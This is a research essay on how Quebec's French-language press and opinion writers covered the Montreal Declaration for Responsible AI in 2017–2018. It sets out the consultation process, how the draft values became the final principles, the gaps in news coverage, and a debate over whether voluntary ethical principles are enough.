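# How Quebec's French-language press covered the Montreal Declaration for Responsible AI, 2017–2018

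## What the Montreal Declaration was and how it was made

The Montréal Declaration for a Responsible Development of Artificial Intelligence is a set of ten ethical principles for people who build, use or regulate AI. Université de Montréal released a first draft in November 2017 and published the final text on 4 December 2018. The Declaration is not legally binding, and people and organizations sign it by choice. Quebec's French-language press covered the project over those thirteen months, and some opinion writers objected that it was voluntary. Judging that coverage depends in part on what the organizers had done and how much they claimed for it.

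### The people and the money

Université de Montréal ran the project with the Fonds de recherche du Québec, the public agencies that fund research in the province. Its best-known advocate was Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the university and a pioneer of deep learning, which trains many-layered neural networks on large amounts of data. Bengio also headed Mila, Montreal's AI research institute. Université de Montréal's *About the Montréal Declaration on Responsible AI* names Marc-Antoine Dilhac, a philosopher of public ethics, as leader of the committee that developed the text. Christophe Abrassart, a professor of design, led the public consultation.

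Nine people wrote the draft. *Démarche et méthodologie* (Dilhac and Abrassart, 2018) lists computer scientists, philosophers, a law professor and a public-health researcher among them. *La Déclaration de Montréal pour un développement responsable de l'intelligence artificielle* (Université de Montréal, 2018) credits 18 people with the final version. Nearly all were academics, but at least one also worked in industry. Joëlle Pineau, who worked on both versions, taught at McGill University and directed Facebook's AI laboratory in Montreal.

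Companies had come to Montreal because the researchers were there. Université de Montréal's *Bilan des délibérations citoyennes de la Déclaration de Montréal IA responsable* (2018), the interim report on the consultation, credits the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research with paying for basic research during AI's "winter", when few others cared about the field. Then deep learning began to produce results. Shortly after the final text came out, Bengio wrote in The Conversation that firms such as Facebook and Google had been spending hundreds of millions of dollars for five or six years to buy AI companies and build in-house expertise. He added that Canada had been among the first countries to adopt a national AI plan. Quebec institutions were investing too. On 13 December 2018, nine days after the Declaration appeared, Mila (2018) announced a partnership with the Caisse de dépôt et placement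 du Québec, which manages the province's public pension money, to house AI start-ups in the same complex as Mila's new premises. The people writing ethical principles for AI often worked near the people investing in it, and sometimes worked with them.

### From the Forum to the final text

The project launched publicly at the Forum on the Socially Responsible Development of Artificial Intelligence, held at Montreal's Palais des congrès on 2 and 3 November 2017. In *Montreal Forum Tackles Ethics in AI*, Travers (2017) put attendance at about 400. The speakers included Bengio, Yochai Benkler of Harvard Law School and Hugo Larochelle of Google Brain, according to *Forum on the Socially Responsible Development of Artificial Intelligence* (2017) by CIRANO, a Montreal research centre on organizations and a partner in the project. At the close, the organizers presented the preliminary version of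 the declaration. Dilhac and Abrassart explain that the organizers deliberately kept it simple and consensual so that the public could interpret it and add to it.

The organizers called the next stage co-construction. Université de Montréal's *Co-construction activities (2017-2018)* dates the first workshop, with about thirty students, to 16–18 February 2018. Eight "citizen cafés" followed between 3 March and 27 April in public libraries in Montreal, Laval, Sainte-Julie and Quebec City. They also held two full-day sessions, on 13 March at the Société des arts technologiques (SAT), an arts centre in Montreal, and on 6 April at the Musée de la civilisation in Quebec City. People who did not attend could answer an online questionnaire or send a written brief.

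The exact end date of this phase is unclear. A 31 March deadline for comments on the draft is unconfirmed, and the meetings continued after that date. Université de Montréal's *La coconstruction de l'automne 2018* (2018) gives an impossible date, "31 avril 2018", for the end of the main activities.

The organizers released their interim results on 14 June. In the autumn they sought people and subjects they had missed in the spring. They met representatives of cultural organizations on 25 September, held a workshop for 26 people at the Canadian cultural centre in Paris on 9 October, and spent 17 October discussing changes in work with about fifty union officials and employees. Graduate students also practised writing policy briefs based on the concerns citizens had raised in the spring.

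The final text was released on 4 December 2018, but sources disagree about where. CIRANO places the official launch at the Caisse de dépôt from 8:30 to 10:30 a.m., with Bengio and Quebec's chief scientist, Rémi Quirion, opening the event. Bengio wrote in The Conversation that the signing took place at the SAT in front of about 500 people, and Université de Montréal's list of activities also puts the launch there. Neither version looks like a mistake, since CIRANO gives hours and speakers, Bengio was present, and the university was the host. There may have been a morning event at the Caisse and a larger one at the SAT later that day, but this is a guess because none of these sources mentions a second venue.

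### What happened in a workshop

The organizers used a method from strategic foresight and asked participants to react to short stories about a possible future, rather than to amend the draft. The stories were set in 2025 and covered five sectors: education, health, work, the "smart city", and justice with predictive policing. In one, a robot looks after an elderly woman with dementia and passes everything it records to her family. In another, a smart refrigerator sends a couple's eating habits to their health insurer.

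Groups of five to eight people, with a facilitator, then wrote down the ethical problems they saw in the story and voted for the most important. Next, they proposed measures that Quebec could take between 2018 and 2020. Finally, they wrote the front page of an imaginary newspaper from 2020 announcing one of those measures.

Dilhac and Abrassart follow one table of eight citizens through a three-hour session in a Montreal library. In the story the group discussed, self-driving cars had their own lanes behind barriers, and cyclists and pedestrians were protesting. After about 45 minutes the group settled on three worries: hackers could attack a centralized traffic system, richer neighbourhoods could get better service, and people could lose the freedom to move about spontaneously and untracked. The group's front page announced a training programme on autonomous vehicles in public libraries.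 Dilhac and Abrassart were pleased, with some reason, that the table had got beyond the usual question of whom a car should hit in an accident. The example also shows how much the format steered people towards designing measures for a technology whose arrival the story assumed.

The organizers reported 15 deliberation workshops and more than 500 participants. Université de Montréal's June report gave both figures for three months of meetings. The final report repeats them, in one place for the same three months and in another for February to October. They cannot be exact for both periods, so they are best read as round numbers. Dilhac later told a House of Commons committee of more than 20 public events over eight months, according to testimony reproduced on openparliament.ca.

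The 500 participants were not a cross-section of Quebec. The organizers recruited them through university networks, social media and the libraries. Dilhac and Abrassart report near-parity between men and women, but also that a large majority had post-secondary education and were aged 19 to 34. Their chart of participants by sex adds up to only 227 people, less than half the total. They also write that the Declaration is not a simple record of what people said at the workshops. It also drew on experts' round tables, the questionnaire and the drafters' own deliberation.

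Participants most often ranked responsibility as the priority, followed by autonomy and privacy. All the tables agreed on three remedies: legal provisions, training for everyone, and independent bodies to oversee AI. In June, Université de Montréal reported that a large majority saw a need to prevent monopolies, and even to limit companies' influence through "more coercive and legalistic" measures. The December report softened this sentence by applying the limit to "large" companies and leaving out the reference to coercive measures.

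### Seven values become ten principles

The preliminary version listed seven values, each in a single sentence. The final text has ten principles, and the table shows the two versions side by side.

| Preliminary version, November 2017 | Final text, December 2018 |
|---|---|
| **Well-being** of all sentient beings | **Well-being** of all sentient beings |
| **Autonomy** of humans, with responsible control over that of computer systems | **Respect for autonomy**: more control for people over their lives and surroundings |
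| **Justice**: an end to discrimination | **Equity**: a just and equitable society; **Inclusion of diversity**: no narrowing of ways of life |
| **Privacy**, with access to one's own data | **Protection of privacy and intimacy** from AI and data-gathering systems |
| **Knowledge**: critical thinking, protection from propaganda | No separate principle |
| **Democracy**: informed participation and debate | **Democratic participation**: systems that people can understand, question and control |
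| **Responsibility**: developers work against the risks | **Responsibility**: humans stay answerable for decisions; **Prudence**: developers anticipate harm and avoid it |
| No equivalent | **Solidarity** between people and between generations |
| No equivalent | **Sustainable development**: strong ecological sustainability |

Most of the changes came from the consultation. The June report had suggested splitting justice into diversity and equity, and adding prudence, the environment and transparency. All except transparency became principles. Transparency became part of democratic participation, which requires that AI decisions affecting someone's life or reputation be justifiable in language that person can understand. Solidarity was not on the June list, but participants had asked for human relationships to be preserved in medicine and other services, and several of its clauses cover this.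 Knowledge was dropped as a heading, but its substance moved to autonomy, which has clauses on critical thinking, digital literacy and the spread of lies.

The two versions also differ in tone and detail. The headline principles use "must" in the final text, whereas the draft said that AI development "should" promote each value. The final text also has 62 numbered clauses under the principles, some of them quite specific. Under these clauses, only a human may decide to kill, competent public authorities must always have access to the code of algorithms, including private ones, and users should be able to tell easily whether they are talking to a chatbot or a person. One clause under responsibility favours developers and users by stating that it is not reasonable to blame them when a reliable system causes harm in normal use. A journalist who reported only the ten headings would have left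 out nearly everything that a company might find costly or helpful.

### The Declaration's account of its own status

Université de Montréal lists three aims for the Declaration: to develop an ethical framework for AI, to guide the digital transition so that everyone benefits, and to open a national and international forum for discussion. The Declaration addresses any person, civil-society organization or company that wants to take part in responsible AI development, including those who want to contest its direction or raise the alarm. It also addresses politicians, saying that citizens expect them to set rules soon. The principles are not ranked, and the drafters meant the document to stay open to revision as the technology changes.

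The Declaration deals with law only briefly, stating that its principles are ethical but that people may translate them into political language and interpret them legally. Dilhac was more explicit before the Commons committee, saying in the testimony on openparliament.ca that the Declaration is not binding but seeks to guide standards, legislation and regulation. He compared it with the Helsinki Declaration, the non-binding code of ethics for medical research. He also said that industry should stop wanting to write the ethical principles itself, or the laws, which are Parliament's business. Bengio similarly said in The Conversation that the principles were meant to form a basis for new rules and laws, and that governments would have to force businesses to use techniques that reduce discrimination. The final report came with public policy recommendations, 35 by Dilhac's count, for AI's developers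 and decision-makers in Quebec and Canada.

Citizens can sign the declaration as individuals, and organizations can sign through a separate form. The text has no procedure for checking whether signatories follow it. On the day of publication, Mila's *Official Launch of the Montréal Declaration for Responsible Development of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) invited all citizens to sign. Université de Montréal's *The organizations and companies that signed the declaration* now counts 306 signatories, including the City of Montreal, McGill University and the Autorité des marchés financiers, Quebec's financial regulator. That total is recent and doesn't show how many had signed by the end of 2018.

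### The outlets

Quebec's French-language press is small, and its main outlets differ considerably in ownership and character. *Le Devoir* is an independent Montreal daily with a modest circulation and an educated readership. It also publishes themed supplements (*cahiers spéciaux*). *La Presse*, the city's big general-interest daily, stopped printing at the end of 2017 and became a non-profit in 2018. Radio-Canada is the French-language service of the federal public broadcaster and runs a large news site. The media company Quebecor owns the television network TVA and the tabloids *Le Journal de Montréal* and *Le Journal de Québec*, both of which run many columnists. *Relations*, a left-wing magazine of social criticism with Jesuit roots, comes out a few times a year, too rarely to follow the news.

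## News reports on the launch, the consultation and the final text

Searches for *Le Devoir* and *La Presse* found no French-language news report on the launch of the Declaration, the public consultation or the final text. Such reports may well exist, since only one search covered *La Presse* and the work ended before reaching Radio-Canada, the news agency La Presse canadienne, *Le Journal de Montréal*, TVA, the business paper *Les Affaires* and the magazine *L'actualité*. These results therefore do not show that Quebec's press ignored the Declaration.

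*Le Devoir* printed articles on AI the day after the Forum closed and the day before the final launch. Bengio kept a long list of press items from the period, and the organizers' press releases are still online. These sources give some idea of what editors considered news about AI in Montreal and what material a reporter assigned to the Declaration would have had available.

### November 2017

Before the Forum opened, its organizers pitched it to reporters in a press release, CNW's *Montréal s'affiche comme un joueur majeur en intelligence artificielle*. Université de Montréal, the Fonds de recherche du Québec and the Palais des congrès said they were determined to make Quebec a *plaque tournante*, or hub, for AI. They also presented the Forum as a chance for experts from the natural sciences, social sciences and humanities to think about developing AI ethically, so an editor could have covered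 the announcement as either a business story or an ethics story.

On 2 November, the Forum's first day, *Le Devoir* carried an item on the risks of AI featuring Jocelyn Maclure, who taught philosophy at Université Laval and chaired Quebec's Commission de l'éthique en science et en technologie, a public advisory body. According to *Dans les médias* (2017), the university's digest of its professors' press appearances, Maclure called it crucial for researchers, industry, decision-makers and civil society to start talking immediately about reducing the risks and sharing the benefits fairly. His appeal was close to the Forum's own programme. The digest doesn't mention the Forum or give the item's headline, and the item could have been a news report, an interview or an opinion piece.

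The only news report found about the Forum is in English, Serebrin's *AI poses ethical double-edged sword, experts tell Montreal conference* in the *Montreal Gazette*. Serebrin opened by writing that AI could eliminate mundane jobs and create tremendous wealth, but also cause widespread unemployment and reinforce inequality. The first person Serebrin cited was Marie-Josée Hébert, Université de Montréal's vice-rector for research and one of the organizers, who saw an opportunity for Montreal to take a leading role in making sure people use AI responsibly.

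*Le Devoir* published a special section on research that weekend (4–5 November), but it mentioned neither the Forum, which had closed on Friday, nor the draft declaration. The lead article, *Les chercheurs veulent croire en de bonnes nouvelles* (Roulot-Ganzmann, 2017), reported researchers' hopes for more federal money. Two articles inside, both by the freelance reporter Etienne Plamondon Emond, covered topics very close to the Forum's.

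In "Un pied à McGill et l'autre chez un géant des technos" ("One foot at McGill and the other at a tech giant"), Plamondon Emond profiled two McGill professors who had just taken charge of corporate AI laboratories in Montreal, Joëlle Pineau at Facebook and Doina Precup at Google's DeepMind. Both insisted that they were still doing basic research, and Pineau said that the aim was to advance AI, not to improve Facebook's products. They had accepted the jobs because the companies let them publish their results, and they kept their university posts for the sake of their students. They complained mainly that Montreal had too few professors to train the people companies wanted to hire.

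Pineau also spoke about transparency, which the article presents as one of her great concerns. She meant publishing computer code so that other scientists could check and reproduce the results. The final Declaration would instead call for an explanation that the person affected by a decision could understand. The profile does not mention that Pineau had helped write the draft the organizers had just released. It quotes only the two professors.

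The other article, "Développer une culture de la conduite responsable en recherche" ("Developing a culture of responsible conduct in research"), is an interview with Ghislaine Cleret de Langavant, who ran Université de Montréal's new office for responsible conduct in research. She wanted to start a discussion about AI, which she preferred to call "digital intelligence". She thought local research-ethics committees could not handle it alone and that people needed other ways to deliberate together. She also thought Quebec had a particular responsibility because so much of the research was happening there. Her university had just hosted a two-day discussion of this kind.

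The omission was probably a matter of timing, since a special section takes time to prepare and Plamondon Emond may have done the interviews well before the Forum. Still, a reader who relied on this section for news of Montreal's AI research would have read about one of the Declaration's drafters, and an ethics official from the university behind it, without learning of the Declaration.

According to a notice on the second page, *Le Devoir*'s special-publications team produced the section with the support of the advertisers who appear in it, and those advertisers had no say over the articles. McGill's two AI researchers appear again two pages after their profile, in an advertisement that calls them pioneers and visionaries. Another advertisement congratulates Bengio and other Université de Montréal professors on winning Quebec government prizes. Universities were paying to promote some of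 the same people whom the paper's reporters were interviewing, though this isn't evidence that an advertiser influenced any article.

### January to October 2018

No report turned up on a library workshop or on the June interim results. The best guide to what other outlets were running is the list of press items on Yoshua Bengio's personal website. For the period from the Forum to the end of 2018, it includes more than a dozen items from Quebec's French-language media, but none of their headlines names the Forum or the Declaration. The only headline on the list that names the Declaration is from an English-language paper, the *National Post*.

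This evidence is weaker than it looks, because Bengio listed press items about himself, so a report that quoted only Dilhac or Abrassart would be missing. A long interview can also cover the Declaration without mentioning it in the headline. Radio-Canada's item of 7 January 2018 on the "benefits and dangers" of AI, which has Bengio's name in its headline, may well be an example. The list also contains mistakes, such as crediting *Les Échos*, a French business daily, with a reply to critics that Bengio had published in *Le Devoir*.

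The press did cover other AI stories, including weapons and the economy. Ten days after the Forum, Radio-Canada ran "Plaidoyer pour un traité contre les robots tueurs", a plea for a treaty against killer robots. On 18 March 2018, about two weeks into the library workshops, it ran an item on making the most of Quebec's "leadership" in AI, as one of 100 ideas for improving the province. In late June *Les Affaires* wrote about a Chinese investor looking for Quebec partners, and in August *Le Devoir* published a look inside Mila. The workshops, such as one in Laval where eight people discussed a refrigerator that informs on its owners, were probably less appealing to editors.

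The most promising item is a set of six articles on AI that *Le Devoir* published on 22 September 2018. Mila listed them on its website the same day.

| Headline | In English | Author |
|---|---|---|
| Vers une plaque tournante de l'IA à Montréal | Towards an AI hub in Montreal | Yoshua Bengio |
| L'IA comme moteur du développement économique | AI as an engine of economic development | Hélène Roulot-Ganzmann |
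| Le gouvernement aura un rôle central à jouer, dit Anglade | Government will have a central role to play, says Anglade | Éric Desrosiers |
| Montréal, une ville de plus en plus intelligente | Montreal, an increasingly smart city | Hélène Roulot-Ganzmann |
| Éthique de l'IA: les citoyens se prononcent | AI ethics: citizens have their say | Etienne Plamondon Emond |
| Une ébullition qui va bien au-delà de Montréal | A ferment that goes well beyond Montreal | Etienne Plamondon Emond |

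Only one of the six headlines, Plamondon Emond's, is about ethics. His article very likely dealt with the consultation. It came out three months after the interim report and three days before the autumn meetings began, and its headline about citizens "having their say" on AI ethics fits what the organizers had been doing. The article itself could not be found, so it is not known whom he quoted, which principles he named or whether he included any critics.

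It is more significant that Bengio, the head of Mila, wrote for a newspaper's coverage of Montreal as an AI hub, and that Mila then drew attention to the result. The Forum's organizers had also used the phrase "plaque tournante" (hub) in their press release. Plamondon Emond had used it in the 2017 profile of Pineau and Precup, when he wrote that the arrival of Facebook and Google confirmed Montreal's role. The expression is common enough in Quebec that nobody needed to copy it, but the people promoting Montreal's AI sector and the people reporting on it were describing it in the same words.

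It is not clear who produced or paid for the September articles, which Mila calls only "a set of articles". Roulot-Ganzmann and Plamondon Emond wrote four of the six, and both had contributed to the special section of November 2017, so the same special-publications team may well have produced the September articles, with advertisers' support. But the 2017 notice covers only the 2017 section, and its assurance about the advertisers does not necessarily apply to articles published ten months later.

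### December 2018

On Monday 3 December, the day before the final text came out, Le Devoir (2018) ran a news report by Karl Rettino-Parazelli on page A3, "Montréal reçoit la part du lion en intelligence artificielle" ("Montreal gets the lion's share in artificial intelligence"). The federal government was spending $30 million on a first group of research chairs in AI. Fourteen of the 29 holders were at Mila and would receive $1 million each. Toronto's Vector Institute had eleven chairs and Edmonton's institute four.

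Rettino-Parazelli named three of the Montreal recipients: Bengio and Hugo Larochelle, who had both spoken at the Forum, and Pineau. The article did not mention the Declaration, but it had no particular need to, since its subject was the chairs. It reported that nearly half the 29 researchers would take their first university post in Canada. Its only quotation came from the press release for the announcement, which praised the chairs as the backbone of a "robust and sustainable" AI ecosystem. It did not quote any researchers or anyone who might have preferred to spend the money differently.

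The Declaration also competed with other AI news for coverage. Quebec's new international observatory on the societal effects of AI was announced on 3 December as well, and Montreal was due to host a G7 conference on AI that month. Canada's visa problems gave reporters a conflict and identifiable victims, which a set of principles lacks. Bengio's list includes a Radio-Canada report from 12 December that the visa system was holding back Montreal's AI ambitions. *Science* reported the same day that Canada had refused visas to dozens of Africans for a big AI conference.

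*Le Devoir* was willing to question universities that week. In its weekend section of 8–9 December, Fortier (2018) used access-to-information requests in *Clémence pour les tricheurs* to investigate how leniently Quebec universities punished plagiarism. Université de Montréal was among those that would not disclose the penalties they had imposed. A reporter covering the Declaration in the same spirit might have asked how many people took part in the consultation, who they were and what the drafters did with their answers.

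The university's press release of 4 December, which the science news site Phys.org published in English as *Developing AI in a responsible way* (2018), quotes three people: Guy Breton, the rector of Université de Montréal; Bengio, a member of the Declaration's steering committee; and Rémi Quirion, Quebec's chief scientist. Breton welcomed the "vast network" that had formed around the social and ethical questions. Bengio went furthest, saying that the Declaration incorporated the concerns of everyone with a stake in the field and "rallies all of civil society around sound principles". This was a large claim for a consultation with some 500 participants, most of them young and well educated. The release mentions more than a year of work and consultation but does not give the number of participants.

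The release does not quote Dilhac or Abrassart, although CIRANO's *Official Launching of the Montreal Declaration* (2018) credits them with unveiling the final text. A reporter who worked from the release alone would have had quotations from a rector, a famous scientist and a public official, but none from the people best placed to explain the wording of the principles.

After the quotations come the ten principles, in one sentence each, and then eight recommendations. Several of these are more concrete than the principles:

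- an independent organization to examine the uses and social effects of AI
- a policy for auditing and certifying AI systems
- a strategy against political manipulation and political profiling online
- a "non-predatory" model of international development that does not abuse poorer countries

The other four concern digital education for citizens, ethics training for people who work with AI, the prevention of discrimination, and the environment. A political reporter could have written a story about the audits or the profiling, but they appear at the end of the release, below the quotations and the list of principles.

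No December news report turned up to compare with the release, so it is unknown how much of this framing reached French-language readers. The texts that circulated came from people involved in the project. Mila and Phys.org both posted the release on their websites. On 6 December the *National Post* published an article with the same title as Bengio's in The Conversation, so it was almost certainly a reprint.

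In The Conversation's *The Montreal Declaration*, Bengio wrote that the text rested on a "vast consensus". Reporters would have needed to check even a friendly source like this one. The article places part of the consultation in bookstores, whereas the university lists libraries, which looks like a translation error. It also dates the first draft to a forum on 2 November 2017, while Université de Montréal's *The Montréal Declaration for a Responsible Development of Artificial Intelligence* dates the launch of the co-construction process to 3 November.

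### What happened to the responsibility principle

The principle of responsibility kept its heading from the draft to the final text, but the developers' duty to work against risks moved to the principle of prudence. A reporter who had covered the draft and then skimmed the ten headings a year later could easily have assumed that the principle of responsibility was unchanged.

Université de Montréal's French edition of the final text gives the principle of responsibility its own page. The press release reduces it to one sentence: AI "must not contribute to diminishing the responsibility of human beings" when someone has to make a decision.

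The release leaves out the numbered clauses, which are the part people might object to. Suppose a self-driving car with a good safety record hits a cyclist. A reader of the sentence in the release would expect some human to be held responsible. But one of the omitted clauses shields developers and users of reliable systems from blame, so it may be that nobody at the company would be.

The clause that reserves the decision to kill for humans was the obvious lead for a news story. *La Presse* had run "Appel à la vigilance contre «les robots tueurs»", a call for vigilance against killer robots, in October 2017, and Radio-Canada had followed in November with its item on a treaty. Editors had therefore already shown that they would cover the subject, and Bengio was available to talk about it. But a reporter had to open the full Declaration to find the clause. No news article that names a principle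 turned up, so it is unknown whether any French-language reporter did.

### Where the missing reports may be

Université de Montréal's *Article de presse*, the press coverage page on the project's website, lists seven items, all posted on 29 August 2023, so it does not help trace the coverage from 2017–2018.

*Le Devoir* is the easiest paper to check because Quebec's national library, BAnQ, has digitized its printed issues. The issue of 22 September 2018 should contain Plamondon Emond's article on the citizens, and perhaps a notice of who paid for the section. Other issues to check first are 3 November 2017 for the Forum, 15 June 2018 for the interim results, and 5 December 2018 for the final text. *La Presse* will be harder to check because it published any reports on the consultation or the final text only in digital form.

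## The argument in the opinion pages over voluntary principles

Opinion pieces on the Declaration have been a little easier to find than news reports, and most of one exchange survives. It began three weeks after the Forum with an essay in *Le Devoir* that does not mention the Declaration, continued a week later with a reply by Bengio, and ended in the spring of 2018 with an editorial in *Relations*. The two critics said little about legal force. They objected mainly to the view of human beings they saw behind AI, and a binding law would not have answered most of that objection.

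### Goulet's essay, 25 November 2017

Marie-Claude Goulet, a physician who taught in Université de Montréal's medical faculty, published "Les menaces technicistes de l'intelligence artificielle" ("The technicist threats of artificial intelligence") in *Perspectives*, Le Devoir's weekend section (2017, p. B 12). The essay was part of a series in which the newspaper challenged a philosophy enthusiast, twice a month, to read a current issue through one thinker's work. Goulet chose Miguel Benasayag, a Franco-Argentine philosopher and clinician who had published *Cerveau augmenté, homme diminué?* ("Augmented brain, diminished human?") the year before.

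Goulet's everyday example is the mobile phone. People who carry one are always connected, and soon they have to be. Work never quite stops, and private life blurs into public life. Benasayag claims more generally that whatever technology makes possible tends to become an obligation. If he is right, technology is not a neutral tool that people are free to use or not. Goulet calls it a factory of values, closely tied to commercial interest in efficiency and productivity. She thinks the billions that multinationals were spending to capture people's time and attention should be warning enough.

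She then turns to what a human being is. On this view, AI researchers are trying to program a "brain without a body", and they treat behaviour as a chain of movements fixed by physics and chemistry. Benasayag replies that a brain belongs to a body with a history and limits, and that things have meaning for people because of those limits, while a machine without limits only accumulates information.

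Goulet reports that Bengio liked to illustrate the future of AI with a smart house that would know its owner wanted coffee at 7 a.m., read out the emails and dim the lights in the evening. She contrasts this with one of Benasayag's patients, a 90-year-old man who complained that making his morning coffee took him more than half an hour. He had to get round the furniture, reach for the filters on tiptoe and choose a cup. Benasayag told him not to despair, because that half-hour was keeping him alive. By Benasayag's reasoning, a smart house that took over the whole job would leave the man worse off even if it never broke down, leaked his data or discriminated against anyone, and a check for misuse would not detect this harm.

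The story doesn't prove as much as Goulet wants it to. Many 90-year-olds would be glad to have the machine, and she doesn't say who should decide. She doesn't reject technology. She follows Benasayag in refusing a "Manichaean" choice for or against it, and wants it to serve life and culture instead of the reverse, but she doesn't say how a government or a laboratory would bring that about. She also asks who could afford such houses when more than a third of humanity cannot meet its basic food needs. That question is more practical, and a set of ethical principles could at least address it.

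Goulet names Bengio and Mila, and notes that Google, Microsoft, Facebook and Amazon had offered millions of dollars to AI research groups, including Mila. She leaves out the two-day Forum at the Palais des congrès that her own university had just helped to organize. She also repeats Benasayag's charge that the developers of new technologies have given up thinking deeply about the ethical and social problems they create, which people who attended the Forum might have resented. That winter, she published a shorter version of the essay, *L'intelligence artificielle* (Goulet, 2018), in the left-wing journal *Nouveaux Cahiers du socialisme*. It adds a sarcastic "Brave New World" after the smart house, but still does not mention the Declaration.

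### Bengio's reply, 2 December 2017

Bengio replied in *Le Devoir* a week later, under the headline "La communauté de l'intelligence artificielle a bien fait ses devoirs" ("The artificial intelligence community has done its homework"). Searches did not find the text, and his website gives only its title and date. The only account of what he wrote is a single hostile sentence in Jean-Claude Ravet's *Relations* editorial, "L'éthique et l'intelligence artificielle" (2018). Ravet found the reply perplexing because it showed so little interest in Goulet's criticism. According to Ravet, Bengio saw only good and bad practices, which the Declaration was meant to distinguish.

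Ravet was arguing a case, but other evidence suggests that he had the outline right. Trudelle (2018), in *Plénière. Intelligence artificielle*, summarized a talk by Bengio for the same journal issue as Goulet's shorter essay. According to Trudelle, Bengio said that films about computers seizing control should not distract people from the real danger, which was misuse. (He has since changed his mind and warns publicly about losing control of AI.) A year after the reply, Bengio himself wrote in The Conversation that people can use new knowledge for good or harm.

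Ravet's portrait is less fair to Bengio's views on power and money. The talk that Trudelle describes covered blanket surveillance, insurers' use of personal data, and political advertising that uses people's voting habits to manipulate them. In his account, private investors were paying for most AI development, so products could arrive before society had agreed to them, and researchers had little power over how others used their work. AI would probably enrich people and countries that were already rich. Some of these points may be Trudelle's own, since he does not always separate his voice from Bengio's, but Goulet could have agreed with most of them.

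### Ravet's editorial, March–April 2018

Ravet's editorial is the only opinion piece found from outside the project that discusses the Declaration at any length. Ravet opens by giving the project's web address and inviting readers to send recommendations. He calls the initiative judicious, because AI research causes great anxiety but also opens up promising innovations. He grants that the drafters know about surveillance, manipulated information and killer robots, and that their principles could inspire legislation.

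He objects that they had centred their ethics on managing risks. If they went no further, he writes, the project could become a "cosmetic exercise" that reassured the public while a technicist ideology that suited the interests of Silicon Valley and Wall Street kept tightening its hold on people's lives. He takes this diagnosis from Goulet, whose essay he summarizes and quotes.

Ravet's argument depends a good deal on what he means by "if things stopped there" (*si on en restait là*). He has just been discussing principles that might inspire legislation, so he could mean stopping at principles without ever getting to law. But he goes straight on to ideology, which suggests that he means stopping at risks without ever asking what AI is for. He makes complaints of both kinds.

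| Ravet's complaint | Could a binding law meet it? |
|---|---|
| AI can be used for surveillance, manipulation and killing | Largely, through bans and penalties |
| Principles may reassure the public and change little | Yes, if someone enforced the law |
| Products like Facebook damage social life even in normal use | Only if the law covered product design as well as misuse |
| AI development serves a technological and financial oligarchy | In part, through tax and competition law |
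| Comparing AI with human intelligence diminishes human beings | No |

Ravet cares most about the last of these. He asks for extreme prudence and collective reflection, but not for a statute, a regulator or a fine. As a first symbolic gesture, he proposes that people stop comparing AI with human intelligence. This is an odd place to start for someone worried about cosmetic exercises, since a change of vocabulary is as voluntary as anything in the Declaration and requires less of a company. Ravet would presumably answer that the comparison has practical effects, because people who see their minds as inferior computers will adapt more readily to machines. That may be true, but he offers no evidence for it.

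Ravet's argument about Facebook is stronger. At the launch, Dilhac had seemed to say that the disaster scenarios had less to do with intelligent machines than with how people used them. Ravet found this strange at a time when people who had built Facebook were voicing regret, and he cited Chamath Palihapitiya, a former executive there, on tools that destroy the social fabric. If Facebook did that damage, it did so while working much as its designers intended, so distinguishing use from misuse doesn't help much. Ravet called the project's neglect of this problem a gap, at the very least.

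By December the drafters had partly filled the gap. Under the final text from Université de Montréal, AI systems must allow people to exercise their mental and physical capacities, which comes close to a rule for the man with the coffee filters. Under other clauses, developers should avoid creating dependence by capturing people's attention, and people have a right to disconnect. There is no sign that the drafters had read Goulet or Ravet, and participants in the consultation could easily have raised the same worries. Still, Ravet's charge fits the one-sentence values of the draft he was reading better than the finished Declaration.

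A company that depends on advertising has a strong reason to hold people's attention. Because the Declaration has no legal force, such a company could sign it and ignore the clause on attention without penalty. Ravet did not make this point, but it is probably the best argument that a voluntary text would fail to prevent the harms that worried him.

The weakest passage in the editorial concerns Nick Bostrom, an Oxford philosopher who had welcomed the initiative. Ravet treats his enthusiasm as a warning sign because Bostrom was a leader of transhumanism, the movement to enhance human beings through technology. But the soundness of the principles does not depend on a supporter's other beliefs, and by 2018 Bostrom was better known for warning that advanced AI could be catastrophic.

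### Bengio's case for starting with principles

In his December 2018 article in The Conversation, Bengio writes that questions about the abuse of technology "ultimately become political" and should be decided collectively. He never argues that voluntary principles are enough. He describes the Declaration as preparation for new laws, because the existing ones did not always fit.

His examples support this. On jobs, he admits that scientists can't do much, since market forces determine which ones disappear. He reports strong support among AI researchers for a kind of guaranteed wage, which only a government could provide. On policing, he describes a feedback loop in which software marks a neighbourhood as risky, the police send more officers there, the officers record more crimes, and the new figures strengthen the software's bias. He wants governments to make businesses reduce this kind of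 discrimination. In medicine, he wants laws that stop anyone from using patients' data against them but still let researchers pool the data to improve treatment.

There is a good case for writing voluntary principles before laws. Legislators in 2018 had few AI laws to copy. Before they could write one, they had to settle what counts as an adequate explanation of an automated decision, who answers for it, and what people should be able to refuse. The consultation put such questions to several hundred people in about a year and gave politicians evidence that the participants wanted legal rules. Drafters can also revise a voluntary text more easily than a parliament can amend a statute. Voluntary principles sometimes gain force later. For example, ethics committees and medical journals hold researchers to the Helsinki Declaration, to which Dilhac compared the Montreal text. If the Montreal text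 was meant to gain force in the same way, Ravet's "if things stopped there" hardly counts against Bengio, who also wanted to go further.

In medical research, which the Declaration of Helsinki covers, an ethics committee can block a trial and a journal can reject a paper. Nobody had similar power over a company releasing an AI product in Montreal, so the plan depended on governments. Bengio's evidence that they would act was his sense of "a strong willingness" in the provinces and in Ottawa to commit to responsible development. He cited no bill or date. A company could sign the Declaration immediately and enjoy the credit for years, whether or not a law followed.

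He also doesn't address Goulet's doubt about whether an easier life is a better one. He comes closest when he discusses truck drivers and asks whom automation is supposed to relieve, and from what. Readers who had followed the exchange in *Le Devoir* may not have seen this article, since its only known reprint was in English.

### How common the complaint was

The search found no other column or letter from 2017–2018 that faults the Declaration for being non-binding, but it ended early, so the complaint may have been more common. Ravet comes closest to making this complaint, though it is not his main point. The clearest statements that voluntary principles would not be enough came from people involved in the project: Bengio; Dilhac, who told members of Parliament that industry should not write the laws; and the workshop participants who asked for legal provisions.

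Independent praise is just as scarce. The only examples are Ravet's word "judicious" and Bostrom's enthusiasm, which Ravet mentions without quoting. The compliments in the December press release came from people running or funding the project. Bengio's article in *Le Devoir* in September 2018 may have contained more, but only its title is known.

A thesis by Senneville Robert at INRS, a Quebec research university, is probably the best place to look for any missing columns. It compares the campaigns around the Declaration's consultation with those around Quayside, a planned high-tech district in Toronto, using twelve interviews and a systematic review of Quebec and Ontario dailies.

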